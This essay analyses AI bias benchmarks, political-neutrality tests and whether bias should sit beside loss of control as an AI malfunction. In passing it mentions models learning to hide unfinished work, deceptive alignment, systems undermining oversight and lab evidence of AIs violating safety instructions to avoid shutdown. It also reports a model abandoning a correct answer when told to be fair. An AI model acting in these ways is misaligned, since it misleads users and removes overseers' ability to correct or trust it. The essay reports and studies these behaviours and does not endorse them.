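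- Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference for which the model picks the correct group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by itself plus the number of times the model picks a group when it should have treated both the same.

If a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where there is a real difference, its difference awareness is 0.6. If it also picks a group in 200 questions where there is no relevant difference, its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on difference awareness, although it would look perfectly fair on most older benchmarks.

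Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two fairest of the ten models on the older benchmarks, scored at least 0.95 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told models to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to neither gender when prompted to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite effect, but the models also differentiated between groups where they shouldn't have.

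People can dispute the value-based questions, especially those on affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues invite users to choose the benchmarks that fit their own views. The factual questions are harder to dismiss, because almost anyone would agree that a de-biasing prompt has made a model worse if it causes a wrong answer about employment figures.

The models in that study date from 2024, but a trace of overcorrection remains in newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, includes results from a test with questions such as which of two book club organisers was forgetful, the 78-year-old or the 22-year-old. The model correctly declined to guess every time the text didn't reveal the answer, and was right 89.9% of the time when it did. When the correct answer confirmed a stereotype, the model was slightly more likely to answer that it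 couldn't tell than when the correct answer contradicted one. Its bias score was −0.91%, where zero means no lean either way.

### Testing for political neutrality

No data can show what a neutral answer about abortion is in the way that employment figures can show whether women are overrepresented in a job. Developers therefore have to define neutrality before they can test for it, and two of the largest developers chose different definitions.

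OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

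OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of US conversations with Claude that touch on politics, policy or social issues at 5.75%. If ChatGPT's share were similar, up to about 0.17% of its political responses would show signs of bias. That is still low, but it relies on OpenAI's own definition and grader.

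Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A model scores high on even-handedness if it helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

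The two tests can give different results for the same chatbot. A chatbot that inflamed liberal and conservative anger equally could score well on even-handedness, but OpenAI's grader would give both answers lower scores. Even-handedness also doesn't require each answer to be balanced, and Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses. The comparison between companies is also slightly uneven, because the Claude models had a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 had no system prompt.

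Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both Anthropic's models and their rivals, which could bias the results, so Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders. They differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Graders with the same instructions can therefore disagree about whether a polite evasion is neutral.

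Scores have since risen. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, partly because it became more even-handed when asked for funny stories with a political point. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave three newer models 99% in October 2026. In the site's own test, a grader from outside Anthropic judged two of those models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. This result is reassuring, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm a figure as precise as 99%.

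Another approach is to ask users whether they perceive bias. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Prompting could make many of the models more neutral and more trusted. A company can reasonably want users' trust, but users may also trust an answer because it leaves out facts they dislike.

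Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition, and governments have a stake in how it is defined. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that bars US federal agencies from buying models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Fortune (2025) reports that the order names diversity initiatives as an example of such ideology. The order applies only to federal purchases, but AI companies want to keep the government as a customer. The Report, by contrast, lists greater representation of marginalised groups among the ways to address bias. Government advisers could therefore disagree about whether a developer who tells an image generator to show more women as engineers is correcting bias or adding the kind that the order is meant to keep out.

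## Whether bias belongs beside loss of control

People who disagree about which outputs are biased may also disagree about whether a biased system has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* puts bias among the malfunctions, next to loss of control, so it treats a biased system as a faulty one. The experts never set out an argument for this, but their definitions imply one:

1. A malfunction is a failure of an AI system that causes harm although the user intends none.
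2. Biased output is a failure of this kind.
3. Therefore bias is a malfunction.

Defining bias as "systematic errors" already assumes the second step, because anyone who accepts that definition must also accept that bias is a failure. The definition leaves open whether the outputs people call biased are errors, which depends on what the system is for.

### Three test cases

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict its loan officers' decisions, using past records in which they turned down many applicants from one district who would have repaid. If the model reproduces those decisions perfectly, it makes no error at the task it was trained on and does not amplify the officers' bias. But the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and the model fails at that whenever it rejects one of them.

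The Report defines reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function", which suggests judging the system by the bank's purpose. By that standard, the faithful copy is a malfunction. But this standard, like the fairness criteria, is hard to apply to open-ended text and pictures, which rarely have an agreed right answer.

*ASTRA*, a classification of AI risks for India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), proposes a test that avoids the question of purpose. A harm counts as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. The harm from the bank's model meets this test because better data would reduce it. Malicious deepfakes also meet it, because stronger safeguards might have blocked them. The test helps decide whether developers can do something about a harm, but it can't separate malfunctions from misuse.

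Suppose the owner of a chatbot company orders its engineers to make the chatbot favour one political party. Under the Report's wording, the harm is a malfunction because the users ask their questions in good faith. But the chatbot is doing what its owner wants, so the case belongs more naturally under malicious use, where the Report already discusses the manipulation of public opinion. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude intended harms, such as the calculated use of autonomous weapons, because "the system is performing exactly as designed".

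The Report's section on loss of control has the same problem, since it covers systems designed to undermine human control. A definition of malfunction that considered the developer's intentions as well as the user's would exclude both deliberate cases. But outsiders would find it hard to apply, because a slant that an owner ordered can look just like one that came from prejudiced raters.

The last case is a hiring model that many firms share. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use one model that always gives the same verdict, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. For real firms, it would fall in between, because their jobs and instructions differ. An audit of any single firm would find the same 20% error rate either way, so it would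 miss the qualified people whom all five reject.

That extra harm comes from wide deployment, which is the defining feature of a systemic risk in the Report. Its section on market concentration describes a similar case, in which a bug causes simultaneous failures because many organisations in finance or healthcare rely on the same few systems. The shared hiring model seems to belong in both categories, because each wrong rejection is a malfunction and shutting the same people out of a whole job market is a systemic harm. This overlap is probably unavoidable, since the Report classifies malfunctions by the user's intentions and systemic risks by how widely people use AI.

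### Dobbe's objections

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded to the Report about a week after it came out, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including the people and organisations around the software.

One objection is that the experts confuse safety with reliability. A perfectly reliable part can make a system unsafe, as when someone uses accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. A system can also be safe with an unreliable part. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, nobody can tell from a model alone whether it will cause discrimination. A model that writes slanted job adverts may do little harm if a trained editor checks each one, while a model that predicts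 a prejudiced manager's choices with perfect accuracy could do a lot of harm.

The best reply is that model-level faults still matter, even if they aren't the whole of safety, because a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products whose owners may never test for bias, and repairing the model can help all of them. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks support both sides. The bias depended on the context, as Dobbe would expect, but an edit inside the models greatly reduced it. The Report also treats bias as more than a technical problem, recommending teams with legal and social expertise and regular audits of systems in use. Dobbe's point is a good reason to test whole hiring processes as well as models, but a model's bias can still be called a fault.

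Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm". The Report focuses on users who mean no harm, but ordinary users can't be expected to spot a hidden flaw. Once researchers have documented the flaw, developers can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it. Dobbe worries that the framing could shift blame onto users, and compares this to a "moral crumple zone", in which a person near an automated system can take the blame for its failure.

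One could reply that "unintended" describes what someone was aiming at and doesn't excuse them. A drug company doesn't intend its medicine's side effects, but it foresees them and has a duty to test for them and warn patients. The Report's section on reliability also attributes part of the problem to companies' incentive to release products before anyone has evaluated them properly. Still, Dobbe is right that the wording leaves out the people with the most power to prevent the harm. After years of published tests, a developer who releases a hiring model today can hardly be surprised by its bias, even if the bias is unintended.

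Dobbe later served as an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report, which kept the malfunction category.

### What bias and loss of control have in common

Both problems can start with flawed feedback in training. Developers can't directly reward a model for being fair or obedient, so they reward something easier to measure, such as the approval of human raters. Raters can pass their political slant on to the model, and if they prefer work that looks finished, the model may learn to hide what it hasn't done. The Report uses "goal misspecification" to mean a mismatch between the objective a developer sets and what the developer wants, and lists it among the terms for understanding loss of control. The definition fits many cases of bias equally well.

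Bias and loss of control can also be hard to detect for similar reasons. Tests of a model's explicit statements can miss both covert bias and what the Report calls deceptive alignment, in which a system at first appears harmless but behaves in ways that conflict with what people want. However, covert bias doesn't require the model to act strategically.

Bias is more directly connected to what the Report calls "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI and stop checking them. They may do this because they trust the system, because it is too fast or opaque to check, or because their competitors have done the same. On a small scale, a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading the CVs will also approve the biased ones. Most research on loss of control, however, deals with AI systems that actively undermine oversight, which have much less in common with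 a biased CV screener.

A shared category may also have a practical benefit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines why researchers in AI safety and AI ethics tend to work separately, and points out that they share some technical aims, such as understanding opaque models and making human supervision reliable. The internal edit that reduced hiring bias is one method that could serve both groups. A minister who opens the Report because of warnings about extinction will also find documented discrimination a few pages earlier.

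### How they differ

Some experts think that loss of control could end in human extinction, which no plausible biased hiring system would cause. But Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, list discrimination alongside biological weapons and loss of human oversight. Their first draft defined categories only for malicious uses of advanced capabilities. They widened it after workshops and policy changes, arguing that the most probable dangers would come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical services. By that argument, illegal discrimination against very large numbers of people could be intolerable even though no single decision is a catastrophe.

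The evidence for the two risks also differs. Researchers can count biased decisions in systems that people already use, while the Report called loss of control "hypothetical" and found broad agreement that AI at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes newer laboratory evidence of AI systems violating their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

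The difference in remedies seems more important for policy. An employer can switch off a biased screening tool and reconsider the people it rejected, and a court can award them damages. These remedies don't fully make up for a lost year of work, but they can be applied after the harm appears. When control is lost, there is by definition no clear way to regain it, so policymakers have to focus on prevention first, possibly before anyone knows how likely loss of control is.

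Different organisations are also responsible for the two risks. Courts and equality regulators already deal with discrimination. *Brainrot* (2026), which examines why companies and academics work on some AI risks more than others, argues that companies are likely to prioritise discrimination because breaking the law could bring fines or suspension. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 Report that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remain voluntary. Existing law can therefore address bias to a degree that it can't address loss of control.

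These differences are good reasons to give the two problems separate budgets, tests and staff, but they don't show that either is in the wrong category. Engineers would call a faulty indicator light and a failed brake both malfunctions without thinking them equally urgent. A reader could, however, wrongly take the shared heading to mean that the problems are similar in size or need the same solution.

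### Does talk of extinction distract from bias?

Critics of the focus on extinction make what *Mind the Gap!* calls the distraction argument. They say that focusing on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. If so, putting bias beside loss of control might lead readers to overlook bias.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

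The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower the ratings for immediate harms, which people considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, though, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

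This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it doesn't settle whether institutions get distracted. A survey respondent can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, but a research institute that hires a specialist in biological weapons may have no money left for a specialist in discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the findings leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

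### What institutions chose

Britain separated the two problems about two weeks after the Report came out. On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, which had helped run the Report's secretariat, became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will instead concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

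In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained that other programmes in the department would deal with bias, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that funds solutions to discrimination. He also cited the Report as a reason to consider dangers from AI models themselves. Kyle used the Report to support work on one of the malfunctions it covers, while taking bias, another of those malfunctions, off the institute's agenda.

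People disagreed about whether this was a change. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the institute's work had never centred on deciding what counts as bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government had earlier promised to address a range of harms to people and society through its institute. He said it was unclear who would do so now.

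The European Union also gave discrimination less prominence in its Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The final version, from July 2025, names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must still look more broadly for risks to fundamental rights, which can include discrimination, but they have more room to decide that this risk doesn't apply.

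The 2026 Report kept reliability and loss of control as malfunctions and dropped the section on bias. Its scope note lists bias, privacy, copyright and the environment among the issues that the previous edition also addressed. In the foreword, Bengio explains that the experts narrowed the scope to emerging risks after extensive consultation. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of others, including the UN's scientific panel. The scope note adds that the Bletchley summit's declaration emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity as risks at the frontier, but also recognised broader concerns such as fairness.

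These reasons don't imply that bias isn't a malfunction, and they don't fully explain why bias was dropped but reliability was kept. Chatbots' factual errors are at least as familiar as their biases, and Hofmann and colleagues found more covert bias in larger models, which suggests that some bias grows with capability. One reason to keep reliability is that AI agents now act with less supervision, so their mistakes can do more damage, but the same is true of bias in an agent that screens job applicants.

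The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, has so far classified bias differently. Its Preliminary Report of July 2026 discusses biased AI under the right to non-discrimination, in two sentences noting that discrimination is illegal in most countries and often affects people who are already vulnerable. Elsewhere, the panel reports that in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This is a reliability failure for the patient, and also a bias if English speakers rarely face such errors. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), so it is too early to tell whether it will replace the detailed treatment that was dropped from the 2026 Report.

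Aggarwal and colleagues, who work mainly at Ashoka University in India, made the opposite choice in the same month as the 2026 Report. They list bias first among social risks, with separate entries for caste, religion, gender, language, disability and location. One example is a credit model that learns from the records of upper-caste city dwellers and treats their habits as the standard for trustworthiness. They leave out AI that escapes human oversight because they consider the risk "speculative in India's current deployment landscape".

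The two documents disagree more about what evidence a risk needs before experts should write about it than about what bias is. Bengio and colleagues chose subjects where uncertainty makes expert analysis most useful, while Aggarwal and colleagues wanted policy to rest on how AI works in India today. Laboratory tests in which models resist shutdown might strengthen the case for the first approach, but they wouldn't satisfy the second, which requires evidence of harm in the schools and lenders where Indians already encounter AI.
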